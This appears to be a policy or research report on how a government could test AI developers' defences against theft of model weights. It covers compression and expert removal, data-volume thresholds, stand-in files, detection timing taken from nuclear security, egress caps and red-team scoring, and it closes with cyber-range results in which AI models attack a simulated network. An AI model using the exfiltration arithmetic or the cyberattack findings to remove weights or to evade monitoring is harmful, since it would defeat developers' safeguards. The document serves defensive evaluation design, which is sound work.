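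RAND advises developers to assume 4-bit weights when they calculate how much data a thief would need to steal, because models perform decently at that precision. The developer may already have rounded the weights to 4 bits. Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, comes in a 4-bit format. In *GSQ*, Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) compressed most of it further, to 2.13 bits per parameter, which would bring a trillion parameters down to about 270 gigabytes. The smaller version largely kept its ability in mathematics and coding, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 89.29 to 76.57. The researchers attribute this drop partly to tuning the compression on data that was mostly mathematics and code.

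Thieves can accept more damage from compression than ordinary users, because they can repair some of it later with further training. Brown and colleagues shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model about sixteenfold this way, with little loss on a test of general knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model lost more, but they gave it much less repair training, so the comparison shows little about the effect of size. Their evidence that still larger models compress better comes from errors in the weights, not from tests of the compressed models' performance. *BiSCo-LLM* (2026) still describes compression to 2 bits or fewer as substantially harder than compression to 3 or 4.

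A thief may also be able to leave out whole parts of the model. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. RAND warned in 2024 that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, later removed half the experts from two open models, with 36 billion and 26 billion parameters, and tested how well they could still write code.

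With the best selection method for each model, neither model did detectably worse on the main coding test, though the larger one lost 4.5 percentage points on a second test. Most of the damage was to other abilities. The larger model's perplexity on general chat, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.2 to 12.0. That damage might not matter to a thief who wanted the model for writing malicious software.

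However, the value of a stolen half depends greatly on which experts it contains. Jha chose the experts after recording how each model used them on a sample made up mostly of coding tasks, and the performance of models that kept a random selection collapsed. A thief whose connection drops halfway through a file is unlikely to have the right half. Removing more experts also does more damage. In *REAP the Experts* (2025), Kimi-K2 did worse on almost every test after losing half its experts than after losing a quarter. A thief who wants to send less data has to compress the weights or select experts before copying, on the developer's computers, where someone may notice the extra work.

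These findings suggest a range of thresholds rather than a single correct one. The sizes below are for a trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits.

| What the thief removes | Size | Share of the original file |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 100% |
| All the weights at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 50% |
| All the weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 25% |
| All the weights at 2.13 bits | About 270 GB | 13% |
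| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 125 GB | 6% |
| 1% of the original file | 20 GB | 1% |

RAND recommends that developers setting limits on outgoing data treat the model as at most a tenth of its actual size in memory, and preferably less. It also doubts that 1% of the weights would be meaningfully useful to a thief, although it cautions that this assessment may change. RAND offered these figures to help developers design defences, so using them as a pass mark is an extrapolation. For the two-terabyte model, they would put the threshold between 20 and 200 gigabytes, so the developer that lost 540 gigabytes would fail. A threshold of 200 gigabytes is probably too generous, because a quarter of the weights, stored at 4 bits each, would take up only 125 gigabytes.

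A threshold fixed in gigabytes would not work for smaller models. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so a thief could remove all of it without reaching even the 20-gigabyte threshold. A percentage of the file size would avoid this problem, but a small enough model's ordinary output could exceed the threshold without any theft, and the referees would have to find any stolen weights within that output. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own approach of capping outgoing data, which works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

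### Adding up what leaves

A low threshold achieves little if the red team can repeatedly take amounts below it. RAND gives the example of letting each approved researcher take 1 gigabyte a month out of a secure environment, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. One researcher would need more than 40 years to remove the 500 gigabytes of a 4-bit trillion-parameter model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months without exceeding any individual quota. That rate, 600 gigabytes a year, would far exceed RAND's example of an overall cap, which is 1% of the weights per year.

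The same applies to different routes. Data can leave over the network, on a drive, from a partner's premises, or hidden in the model's answers to customers. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues requires transfers too large for the network limit to travel on encrypted drives, so a meter on the network would not record them. They also warn that an attacker can get data out by combining operations that the system permits individually.

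The count should therefore cover every route for the whole test and include each piece of the model only once. Suppose the threshold is 100 gigabytes. The red team sends out 80 gigabytes over the network in the first week and carries out 70 gigabytes on a drive in the third, 20 of which it had already sent. It has removed 130 gigabytes of distinct weights, so the developer fails, although neither removal reached the threshold alone.

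Slow leaks are harder to score because a test can end before a real theft would. If the red team removes 10 gigabytes a month and nobody notices, it will have 20 gigabytes at the end of a two-month test but could have had 120 after a year. The government could count the projected amount, but it would have to assume that the developer would keep missing the leak, which becomes less certain the longer the projection runs.

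### Measuring a theft that leaves nothing missing

The most reliable place to measure the loss of weights is where the red team receives the data. Staff at a nuclear fuel facility can look for theft by comparing the material on hand with their records, although measurement errors may hide a small loss. This check does not work for copied weights because the original file stays in place. Logs may record that someone read the file, but a capable intruder may be able to alter them.

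If the team took the real weights, the test would put another complete copy on the contractors' computers, which would then need protection too. A stand-in file avoids this. The simplest is the same size as the weights and sits on the same server, with the same permissions and encryption.

The contents of the file still matter, because a red team could compress two terabytes of zeros to almost nothing and claim to have removed them all. Random numbers would prevent this, but they don't work as a model, so nobody could tell whether a heavily rounded copy would have been usable.

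An openly released model of similar size would solve this problem. The red team could quantise it or leave out some of the experts, and officials could run whatever arrived to see how well it worked. But the red team could download the same model from the internet, so the government would need to mark its own version.

Brown and colleagues tested a suitable kind of mark, a 128-bit code hidden in one layer of a model and long enough to record when and where that copy originated. They could still recover the code after ordinary further training, but they didn't test whether someone could remove it deliberately. The government would have to mark every layer in case the red team took only some of them, and check that the marks survived compression. If each copy had its own mark, officials could also tell which server the stolen weights came from.

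Some tests don't need a model. RAND's SL4 safeguards include software inside the protected system that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an outside address. They also include a team that starts on the weights server and searches for ways to get information out. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues also requires exfiltration tests, but lets each developer decide how often to run them. These tests are good checks on whether information can get out, but they provide no evidence about whether an intruder could have reached the server.

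### What the substitution costs

A stand-in file can make the developer's security look better or worse than it is. If the alarms are set to monitor the real weights by name, copying the stand-in may not trigger them, and the developer could fail unfairly. The developer could also pass too easily. Someone has to create the file, set its permissions and keep routine clean-up from deleting it, so at least a few employees will know about the test. If the security staff know that nobody has a legitimate reason to open the file, they will recognise the attack as soon as someone does.

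Some developers may create files like this on purpose. RAND describes decoys, or honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when anyone opens it. It notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective. The referees would need a list of the developer's decoys so that a red team couldn't win by stealing one.

A test that uses an idle file also leaves out attacks on memory. To include them, the developer would have to load the stand-in model onto real chips and have it answer realistic requests, which would tie up expensive hardware throughout the test.

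The developer could reduce some of these problems by putting the stand-in through its normal release process as a new internal model with an ordinary code name, so that most staff would have no reason to treat it differently. The government could also combine the stand-in with the check of 10,000 random positions in the real weights. If the red team passed that check and then removed the stand-in from the same server by the same route, it would have demonstrated both reading and removal. This would still leave some doubt about whether the developer's alarms would have caught the team reading all two terabytes of the real file.

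## Timing: detecting and stopping a copy before it is complete

An alarm that goes off while an intruder is copying the weights is useful only if the developer can still stop the copy. Nuclear security specialists call detecting an intruder early enough to stop them "timely detection", and they have a standard method for checking whether a site has it. They developed the method for guards and fences, so applying it to data is an inference, but most of the arithmetic carries over.

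### Timely detection at a nuclear site

Neither of the two obvious measures of how well a site can stop intruders is adequate on its own, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), a guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. One measure compares the least time the intruders need with the time the guards need to respond. A site could do well on it because of a thick wall, even if intruders could cut through the wall unnoticed. The other measure is the chance that at least one sensor detects the intruders. That chance could be high because of a sensor on the target itself, which would go off too late for anyone to act.

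They therefore count an alarm only if the guards can still arrive before the intruders finish. Detection requires both a sensor that raises the alarm and someone who receives it and checks whether it is real. The response time includes alerting the guards, arming them and moving enough of them to the right place. Anything that delays the intruders before detection is not counted, because no guards are on the way yet.

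The critical detection point is the last place on the intruders' route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. In a hypothetical theft of a container of uranium from a vault, the guards need five minutes to get into position.

| Thieves' step | Chance that it raises an alarm | Time the thieves still need |
|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 50% | 9 minutes |
| Break through the building's door | 80% | 7 minutes |
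| Open the vault | 90% | 4 minutes |
| Climb back over the fence | 95% | 1 minute |

Here the critical detection point is the building's door. The probability of interruption, P(I), is the chance of at least one alarm up to and including that point. If the alarms are independent of each other:

P(I) = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9

The chance of an alarm at some stage is 99.95%, but one theft in ten would still succeed before the guards arrived. If the guards needed eight minutes, only the alarm at the fence would come early enough, and P(I), the probability of interrupting the theft, would fall to 50% with the same sensors. An employee already inside the building would start beyond the critical detection point, so P(I) would be zero.

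The guards also have to win once they arrive. The probability of neutralisation, P(N), is the chance that they defeat the intruders after interrupting them. The effectiveness of the defences along one route, P(E), is:

P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

With a P(N) of 0.8, the defences in the example would be 72% effective. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training text on assessing nuclear security, gives this formula and rates a whole site by its weakest route.

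The formula is easy to misuse, though, because both probabilities have to describe the same scenario. If the first guards to arrive are too few to win, for example, a P(N) that assumes the full force is there will make the site look safer than it is. The course's classroom exercises take P(I) from one computer model and P(N) from a cruder one, then multiply them. The course calls this shortcut "now-discredited" and says practising analysts would simulate the whole attack instead.

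Whitehead and colleagues put the same product into a formula for risk:

risk = frequency of attack × (1 − P(I) × P(N)) × consequence

They concede that the frequency is very hard to estimate. A test of an AI developer would provide evidence only about the middle term, the chance that an attack gets through.

### Keeping intruders out or keeping the material in

Thieves have to carry out what they steal, so a site can stop them either before they reach it or before they leave with it. The Department of Energy's *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), a draft set of rules for the department's contractors, distinguished two main strategies. In a denial strategy, guards keep intruders away from the nuclear material. The draft required this where access alone was too dangerous, for example because intruders might set off a nuclear explosion there. In a containment strategy,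 guards prevent anyone from removing the material. The draft required this for, among other things, smaller quantities that thieves could combine into a more dangerous amount.

These rules are no longer in force. In August 2026, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) replaced a series of later orders with one that leaves more to the judgement of each site. But *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on security design, makes much the same distinction as that draft, using the terms "ingress denial" and "egress denial". It suggests keeping intruders out of weapons stores, partly because they could turn the weapons on the guards. For theft of ordinary property, it describes stopping the thieves on the way out as more appropriate, because the guards can then also use the time the thieves take to leave.

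Evaluators have judged exercises on this too. The *Tactical Exercise Planning Handbook* (Telfair, Moul and colleagues, 1989) lists "Response and Denial or Containment" among the headings for assessing guards at US nuclear fuel facilities.

For model weights, an access rule tests a denial strategy and a volume rule tests a containment strategy. Security staff also use "containment" to mean cutting a connection, which is one way to carry out a containment strategy. A weights file can't injure anyone who tries to protect it, which removes one reason to insist on denial, although an intruder with access might alter the file. The case for containment depends mainly on how long the file takes to copy out. The developer has a realistic chance of stopping a copy that takes a day, but if it takes a minute, the developer has to stop the intruder earlier.

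The International Training Course describes a stricter goal for theft: interrupting the thieves before they remove the target from its location. This also simplifies the analysis, because analysts don't have to include the way out. Including it squares the number of possible routes, so a site with ten ways in has 100 routes to check. A developer has a similar problem, because someone who breaks in over the network might leave with a drive.

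### The condition for stopping a copy

If data leaves at a steady rate, the loss is:

volume lost = transfer rate × (time to detect + time to contain)

The time to detect runs from when the first byte of weight data leaves until someone recognises that the weights are being copied. The time to contain runs from then until the last byte leaves. The developer passes if the total amount of weight data that leaves over both periods is below the volume threshold.

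Network speeds are usually measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, with eight bits to a byte. At 100 megabits a second, an intruder copies out 45 gigabytes an hour. A developer that takes six hours to detect the copying and two more to contain it therefore loses 360 gigabytes (45 gigabytes an hour × 8 hours).

Whether that is a pass depends on how much data the red team must copy. If the model takes up one terabyte and the red team needs all of it, the developer passes with about 14 hours to spare. If 100 gigabytes is enough, the developer failed after two hours and 13 minutes, long before anyone noticed. The result depends just as much on the transfer rate.

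| Transfer rate | Time to lose 100 GB | Time to lose 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 9 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |

A copy has a critical detection point too, which the government can express as a volume:

latest useful alarm = volume threshold − transfer rate × time to contain

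If the threshold is 100 gigabytes, the intruder copies 45 gigabytes an hour and containment takes two hours, the developer has to notice the theft within the first 13 minutes, before 10 gigabytes have been copied. Cutting containment to half an hour would raise that limit to 77.5 gigabytes and give the developer an hour and 43 minutes to notice, about eight times as long.

At 10 gigabits a second, the copy would be complete before the same half-hour response could stop it, even if the alarm went off as soon as copying began. The developer would therefore have to catch the intruder before the copying started. An automatic system that cut the connection within ten seconds would limit the loss to 12.5 gigabytes, but it would have to act before anyone had checked the alarm.

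Detecting an intruder before any data leaves also counts, just as detecting one at the perimeter does. If staff find and remove the intruder before any copying starts, nothing is lost. How much credit a developer deserves for stopping an attack at each earlier stage is a separate question.

### When the clock stops

Guards who surround a gang have interrupted it, but they haven't neutralised it until the gang surrenders, flees or can no longer fight. Similarly, closing one exit interrupts an intruder who has several ways to send data, but doesn't neutralise them. Suppose a red team is copying different parts of the file through two exits, each at 100 megabits a second. The developer notices after 30 minutes, closes the first exit 15 minutes later and closes the second three hours after noticing. By then, 34 gigabytes have leaked through the first exit and 158 through the second, for a total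 of about 191. If the referee had stopped the clock when the first exit closed, they would have recorded only 68 gigabytes, and the developer would have passed a test with a 100-gigabyte threshold.

The clock should stop only when weight data stops reaching the red team and does not resume before the test ends.

The government can find out how much the red team took by measuring what arrives, without using the formula. The formula helps because that volume depends partly on how the team chose to work. A team that copies at 20 megabits a second for eight hours removes 72 gigabytes, and the developer passes. If the connection could have carried 100 megabits a second, a thief in a hurry might have taken 360 gigabytes in the same eight hours. But the government can't simply multiply the result by five, because a faster copy might have raised the alarm sooner.

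Whitehead and colleagues deal with this by assuming the worst at each stage. In their calculation, intruders try to avoid detection until the critical detection point and then finish as quickly as they can. A cautious referee could similarly use the observed copying rate until detection and the maximum rate afterwards. In this example, the referee would count 54 gigabytes for the first six hours and 90 for the last two, a total of 144 gigabytes, and the developer would fail. Since this penalises the developer for something that didn't happen, the rules would have to include this method before the test. It would be fairer to have the red team make a second copy at full speed.

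### Slowing the copy down

Developers can gain time to detect and stop a copy with an egress limit, a cap on how fast data may leave a protected network. Anthropic announced its first version in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the controls restrict data flow out of the computing environments that hold model weights. The weights are so large that a thief has to move an unusual amount of data, which security systems can detect and block.

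Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other safeguards. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make stealing weights before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of the company's other security. That goal is close to the timing condition, but Anthropic gave neither a transfer rate nor a detection time, so outsiders can't calculate how much a thief could take. The company also reported that, to set the limits, it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

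Anthropic said in the report that it was still working to resolve and reduce exceptions to its controls. An exception for one busy server could matter more than the limit on all the others, so the red team should measure how fast data can leave instead of taking the rate from a policy document. Anthropic also described the main threat as sophisticated non-state attackers, and put state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company outside the scope of these protections. A red team that imitated a leading intelligence agency would therefore be testing the limits against an attacker they weren't meant to stop. That may be worth doing if the government says so in the result.

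Under Anthropic's approach, someone or something still has to notice the theft. Thiergart and colleagues, in their draft standard for SL5, want a cap that works even if nobody does. Hardware would enforce it, and developers would set it according to the model's size and the attackers they expect, so that removing the weights would take unacceptably long. The formula gives the highest rate that would keep the loss within the threshold:

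highest safe rate = volume threshold ÷ (time to detect + time to contain)

| Time until the developer stops the copy | Highest safe rate for a 100 GB threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 222 Mbit/s |
| 8 hours | 28 Mbit/s |
| 1 day | 9 Mbit/s |
| 30 days | 0.3 Mbit/s |
| 1 year | 0.025 Mbit/s |

The last rate is slower than a dial-up modem from the late 1990s. It would carry roughly 800 tokens of text a second, assuming four bytes per token. That might be enough for a small research group to read a model's answers, but it is far too little for a public chatbot. (RAND's example of a cap, 1% of the weights a year, would be stricter still for a two-terabyte model, at 20 gigabytes.)

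Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within a low cap. A developer can put the systems that need the most data inside the protected area, or process results there and send out only a summary. It can also remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out. These measures look more practical for a model that only the company's researchers use than for one with millions of customers. A developer might therefore meet the timing condition for its newest, unreleased model but fail it for the copies that serve the public.

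A hardware cap also makes the test shorter. To learn whether a developer would notice a slow leak within a year, the government would have to wait a year. To check a cap, the red team can send dummy data as fast as possible for an hour, and officials can calculate how much would get out in a year at that rate. This is convincing only if nobody can raise the cap without the developer noticing, so the team should also try to raise it unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues still want monitoring and a running count of outgoing data as well as the cap.

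### Why average detection times mislead

Security teams often report their mean time to detect an attack, their mean time to contain it, and dwell time, which is how long an intruder was in the network before anyone found out. These measures help track whether a team is improving, but a developer can have good averages and still lose its weights.

Suppose a red team starts ten separate copies of a stand-in file, each at 100 megabits a second. The developer stops nine of them after 20 minutes, when each has removed 15 gigabytes. The tenth runs for ten hours and removes 450 gigabytes. The mean time to stop a copy is 78 minutes and the median is 20. Both are well within the 133 minutes that a 100-gigabyte threshold allows, but the tenth copy alone is more than four times the threshold.

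The averages can also leave out the worst cases. An eleventh copy that nobody noticed would have had no detection time, so it would not have changed the mean. Referees can avoid this because, unlike the developer, they know about every copy the red team made. They should list each missed copy as undetected until at least the end of the test.

Even without such extreme cases, the risk of missing the limit can be substantial when the average response time is within it. The International Training Course mentions a program called EASI that assumes delay and response times follow a bell curve. On that assumption, a developer that takes 100 minutes on average to stop a copy, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, will miss the 133-minute limit about 13% of the time. The real figure could well be higher, because a bell curve makes little allowance for very long delays, and an alarm that staff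 overlook on a Friday evening may wait until Monday.

Another problem with dwell time is that it is measured from the break-in, while the timing condition depends on what happens after copying starts. An intruder could spend three weeks in the office network without reaching the weights, but one who is there for only a day could remove a terabyte in 13 minutes over a fast enough connection. A short dwell time still gives intruders fewer opportunities.

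A limit for each case is closer to what a test needs. The Department of Energy's 1997 draft set such limits for Top Secret documents, which are also easy to copy. Contractors could keep them in an approved locked container if an alarm would bring guards within 15 minutes, or if guards inspected the container every two hours. A burglar who breaks in at a random moment between inspections has an hour on average, but one who has just watched the guard leave has two. Neither limit would be much use if the container opened in seconds, because photographing a document takes very little time. The lock has to delay the burglar, much as an egress limit delays someone copying weights.

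For weights, the most informative figures would be the largest volume the red team removed in any one attempt and the share of attempts that crossed the threshold. A thief needs to succeed only once, and stopping later attempts doesn't undo the theft, so a single failure should be able to decide the result, though a developer could reasonably object that the failure was a freak event.

### What the referees should record

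To apply the timing condition, the referees need a record that doesn't depend on what either side remembers. Five times would be enough for each copy:

- when weight data first reaches the red team;
- when the first alarm goes off;
- when a member of staff recognises a possible theft;
- when someone orders the connection cut;
- when the data stops arriving.

The gaps between these times show what the developer needs to fix. In the example with the 360-gigabyte loss, the alarm might have gone off after ten minutes and then sat in a queue for almost six hours. In that case, another person on the night shift might have prevented most of the loss, while better sensors would have made little difference. If staff spent most of the two hours of containment looking for a manager with the authority to disconnect a server, the developer could give that authority to the staff on duty.

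The government can learn more from the exercise if the red team makes several copies of different sizes at times the referees know in advance. If the developer reacts to a 50-gigabyte transfer but not to a 5-gigabyte one, the government learns roughly how large a transfer must be before the developer detects it. It can then compare that size with the latest useful alarm.

The referees should also count how many legitimate transfers the developer blocks by mistake. Whitehead and colleagues judge the checks at a site's entrance by how many authorised people get through in a given time, how often authorised people are turned away, and how many impostors are admitted. A developer that expected a test could pass easily by cutting off every large transfer for a month, but its researchers would soon demand that the transfers be restored. If the developer blocked far more legitimate transfers during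 the test than in an ordinary month, the result is weak evidence of how secure it normally is.

### Noticing after the copy is complete

A developer that discovers a theft an hour after the copy is complete has failed the timing condition. It is still in a much better position than a developer that never finds out, and there is a reasonable case for giving it some credit.

The only late response that can undo the loss is to replace the encryption key and destroy the old one, and it works only if the thief never got the old key. Under a volume rule that counts only readable weights, the developer would then pass without special credit.

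Other late responses limit the damage without reversing it. The developer can fix the security gap before it trains its next model. It can also warn the government, which might then protect important systems against whatever the stolen model does well. A few weeks' warning could be valuable if the model is good at hacking. Investigators might also identify the thief, which could lead to arrests or sanctions and deter others.

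For nuclear material, the Department of Energy's 1997 draft also required guards to try to recapture the material or pursue the thieves if the other strategies failed. Recovering stolen uranium removes the danger if the guards find all of it. For classified information, the draft outlined a strategy of detecting and deterring disclosure and removal, and the outline didn't include recapture. Seizing a server holding stolen weights would achieve much less than recovering uranium, since there may be other copies.

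A test also provides poor evidence about most of these benefits. The government can check whether the developer noticed the theft, preserved its logs and called the right people, but not whether the police would have caught a real thief, because the red team has permission to be there and no reason to hide afterwards.

Late detection therefore shouldn't turn a fail into a pass, but the test should still measure it. Otherwise, developers would have less reason to keep good logs, and the government wouldn't find out whether it would hear about a real theft. The government could set a separate deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for noticing and reporting a completed copy, and publish that result beside the verdict on the theft itself.

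## Scoring how far the attackers got

Under a volume rule, a developer passes whether the red team gave up at the login page or came within one step of success. A score for the attackers' progress can distinguish these cases and show which defence stopped the attackers, but it is harder to tell whether a lower score means a safer developer.

### A chain for weight theft

To score progress, the government first has to divide the attack into stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, criticises existing tests of AI models' hacking ability for having "no systematic reasoning" about the phases of an attack. It proposes examining the whole attack chain. The paper is about testing AI attackers, but an attack chain is just as useful for testing a defender. A simple version for weight theft has five stages.

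| Stage | The red team completes it when it | Matching loss rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Can use an account or machine inside the developer's systems | None |
| Wider access | Gains rights or reaches systems that its first foothold didn't give it | None |
| Reaching the weight store | Connects to a system that holds the weights | Access rule |
| Reading | Can read the weights unencrypted | Reading rule |
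| Removal | Gets more readable weight data out than the volume threshold allows | Volume rule |

These definitions describe what the red team has gained but not how, which matters because attackers don't always go through the stages in order. A corrupt engineer with access to the weights starts at the third stage, and someone who steals a researcher's laptop containing an unencrypted copy may complete all five at once.

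Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, handles such shortcuts with attack trees, which are branching diagrams that record what each step depends on (*CyScenarioBench*, 2025). A government could get much of the same benefit by drawing a separate chain for each copy of the weights and scoring the red team on the copy where it got furthest.

### Three ways to score the same attacks

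Suppose a red team makes ten separate attempts on one developer, with these results:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Attempts that completed it | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Wider access | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Reaching the weight store | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Reading | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Removal | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The simplest score counts the stages completed. The red team completed 20 stages in ten attempts, an average of two out of five. The average is easy to explain, but it doesn't show that three attempts reached the last barrier. The score also depends on how finely the government divides the chain. If it split entry into six smaller steps and left the other four stages whole, a red team that only got in would score six out of ten instead of one out of five.

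A second method gives more points for some stages than for others. The points could reflect how close each stage is to the harm or how difficult it is. Irregular has a formula for difficulty, described in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. It rates the steps of an attack scenario, usually from 0 to 10, and combines the ratings s₁ to sₙ as follows:

scenario difficulty = orchestration ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

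"Orchestration" is a rating of how hard the whole operation is to plan and coordinate. Because of the exponentials, each extra point multiplies a step's contribution by about 2.7, so the hardest step dominates the total.

Irregular uses the formula to rate scenarios before anyone attempts them, so using it to score an attacker's progress is an adaptation. If the five stages of weight theft had difficulties of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and each stage earned points in proportion to the exponential of its difficulty, the stages would be worth about 1, 3, 9, 23 and 64 points out of 100. The three best attempts in the example would each score 36 points, although each completed four of the five stages.

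That looks more sensible than 80%, but it depends heavily on the ratings. If the referees had rated removal at 5 instead of 7, the same three attempts would have scored 81. Irregular rates each step by how hard it would be for people. It uses reference tables and a second reviewer, but still calls the scale subjective. A developer that knew how the scoring worked would have good reason to argue for a high difficulty rating on the stage where it expected to stop the attackers.

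Irregular also publishes the score for each step beside the total. In its worked example, based on the methods of a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the eighth of ten steps scores 3.4 and the ninth scores 0.8. Readers could not see that difference from the total of 5.4 alone.

The third method keeps the stages apart. For each one, it asks how often the red team got through, given that it had reached that stage:

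chance of getting through a stage = attempts that completed it ÷ attempts that reached it

The last column of the table shows these percentages. Encryption stopped none of the three attempts that reached the weight store, so the developer should find out why. The controls on removal stopped all three, which is encouraging, though three attempts are very few.

The drawback is that the method needs repeated attempts. After a single exercise, the figure for each stage is 0%, 100%, or missing if the red team never reached that stage.

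### When the chances can be multiplied

If attackers have a 50% chance of getting through each of five stages, their chance of stealing the weights seems to be:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125, or about 3%

This is a reassuring result from five mediocre defences. Whether it is correct depends on where the 50% figures come from.

For the ten attempts above, multiplying the shares gives the correct overall result without any assumption, because each share covers only the attempts that had completed every earlier stage. The first four shares multiply to 30% (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1), which matches the three attempts in ten that could read the weights.

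A government is more likely to test some stages separately, for example by starting one team outside the network and another on the weight server. Multiplying those results is correct only if the stages are independent, meaning that getting through one doesn't change the chance of getting through the next. (The chance of an alarm in the earlier example of the uranium vault relied on the same assumption.)

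Multiplying the success rates of separate stages underestimates the chance of theft when the stages share credentials. Suppose an attack has five stages, one administrator's login opens all of them, and attackers have a 50% chance of obtaining it. Separate tests would find a 50% success rate at each stage, which multiplies to about a 3% chance of theft. The actual chance is 50%, sixteen times the calculated figure, because attackers who have the login get through every stage.

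A milder version does nearly as much damage. Suppose attackers get the login in only 20% of attacks. In the other 80%, they have to defeat each stage separately, with a 37.5% chance at each. The average for each stage is still 50% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375), but the chance of theft is:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^5 ≈ 0.21, or 21%

Almost all of that comes from the shared login. The developer would gain far more by limiting what the login can open than by improving any one of the five defences.

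Shared staff create a similar problem. If one analyst handles every alarm at night and is busy, attackers may get through several stages that would each have stopped them on another night. Dependence can also help the developer, because an alarm at the second stage may lead staff to watch the third more closely. In that case 3% would be too high. The referees can't tell from separate tests which effect is larger, so they need at least some attempts that run from beginning to end. They can also list the accounts, software and people that more than one stage relies on, and treat the product as a lower estimate if the list is long.

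### Flags and leg-ups

European financial authorities use flags to record progress in a single long test. In the threat-led penetration tests described in the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the red team tries to capture flags, which are agreed targets, such as a particular file, that prove it got somewhere. Each system in scope should have at least one flag, according to *What's new for TIBER-EU?* (2025), a guide to the revised framework by the security company NVISO. Under the framework, a test needs to cover at most ten critical or important business functions.

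The red team lists the flags in its plan before the attack. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test reports requires the team to report which flags it reached and which it didn't, and to link each one to confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three things that computer security traditionally protects. A test of weight protection could use the same scheme. The flag for wider access might be a random number in a file on an internal server, and the flag for reading might be the correct values at 10,000 random positions in the weights. The flag for removal would be the stand-in file, or enough of it to cross the volume threshold.

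A red team that gets stuck early would miss most of these flags, and the firm would learn nothing about its later defences. The control team, the few people at the firm who know about the test, can then provide a leg-up. The ECB guidance defines this as help or information that lets the red team continue along a path when it can't advance alone, including for lack of time or resources, and has no reasonable alternative. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test plans requires the plan to describe when and how the control team will give leg-ups, and the final report must list every leg-up given.

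That record is essential because a red team that receives help hasn't achieved its result alone. In a hypothetical six-week test, for example, the team might fail to get in for three weeks, after which the control team gives it an ordinary employee's login.

| Stage | What happened | What the referees should record |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The team failed for three weeks, then received a login | Held for three weeks; leg-up |
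| Wider access | The team took over an administrator's account | Completed from the leg-up |
| Reaching the weight store | The administrator's account could connect to it | Completed from the leg-up |
| Reading | The team could read the weights unencrypted | Completed from the leg-up |
| Removal | Staff cut the connection after 5 gigabytes | Held below the threshold |

In effect, the leg-up ended a test against an outsider and began one against an attacker who already has a valid login, such as a bribed employee. If the team had gone on to remove the weights, the developer would have failed the second test but not the first. A score of "four stages out of five" would be wrong because the team completed none unaided, but a score of zero would be just as misleading because anyone who obtained an employee's login might have done the rest.

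The entry "held for three weeks" also covers only those three weeks. If the control team helped because time was short, a more patient attacker might have got in during the fourth. Leg-ups can spoil the evidence on detection too. A login that the control team hands over won't set off the alarms that stealing it might have, so the referees can't conclude that the developer would have missed the theft.

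Leg-ups also bring back the problem of independence. Suppose outsiders get in on two attempts out of ten, and teams that start with a login remove the weights on three out of ten. Multiplying these rates gives outsiders a 6% chance of removing the weights. But the outsiders who are good enough to get in may be better than average at the remaining steps, or may obtain a more powerful login than the one the control team chose. The real chance could then approach its upper limit of 20%, the chance of getting in.

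### What average progress hides

The largest public record of stage-by-stage scores comes from tests of AI models on cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a corporate network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes an attack path of 32 steps across four sections of the network and about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Models usually get ten runs each, and the published score is the average number of steps they complete.

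That average can hide the result that matters most for theft. The following scores come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and NIST's report on Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | 22 | 3 of 10 |

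Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 completed almost the same number of steps on average, but of the two, only Kimi K3 took over the whole network, in one of its ten runs. That run raised its average, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps and the other seven averaged about 18, so its average of 22 doesn't describe a typical run either.

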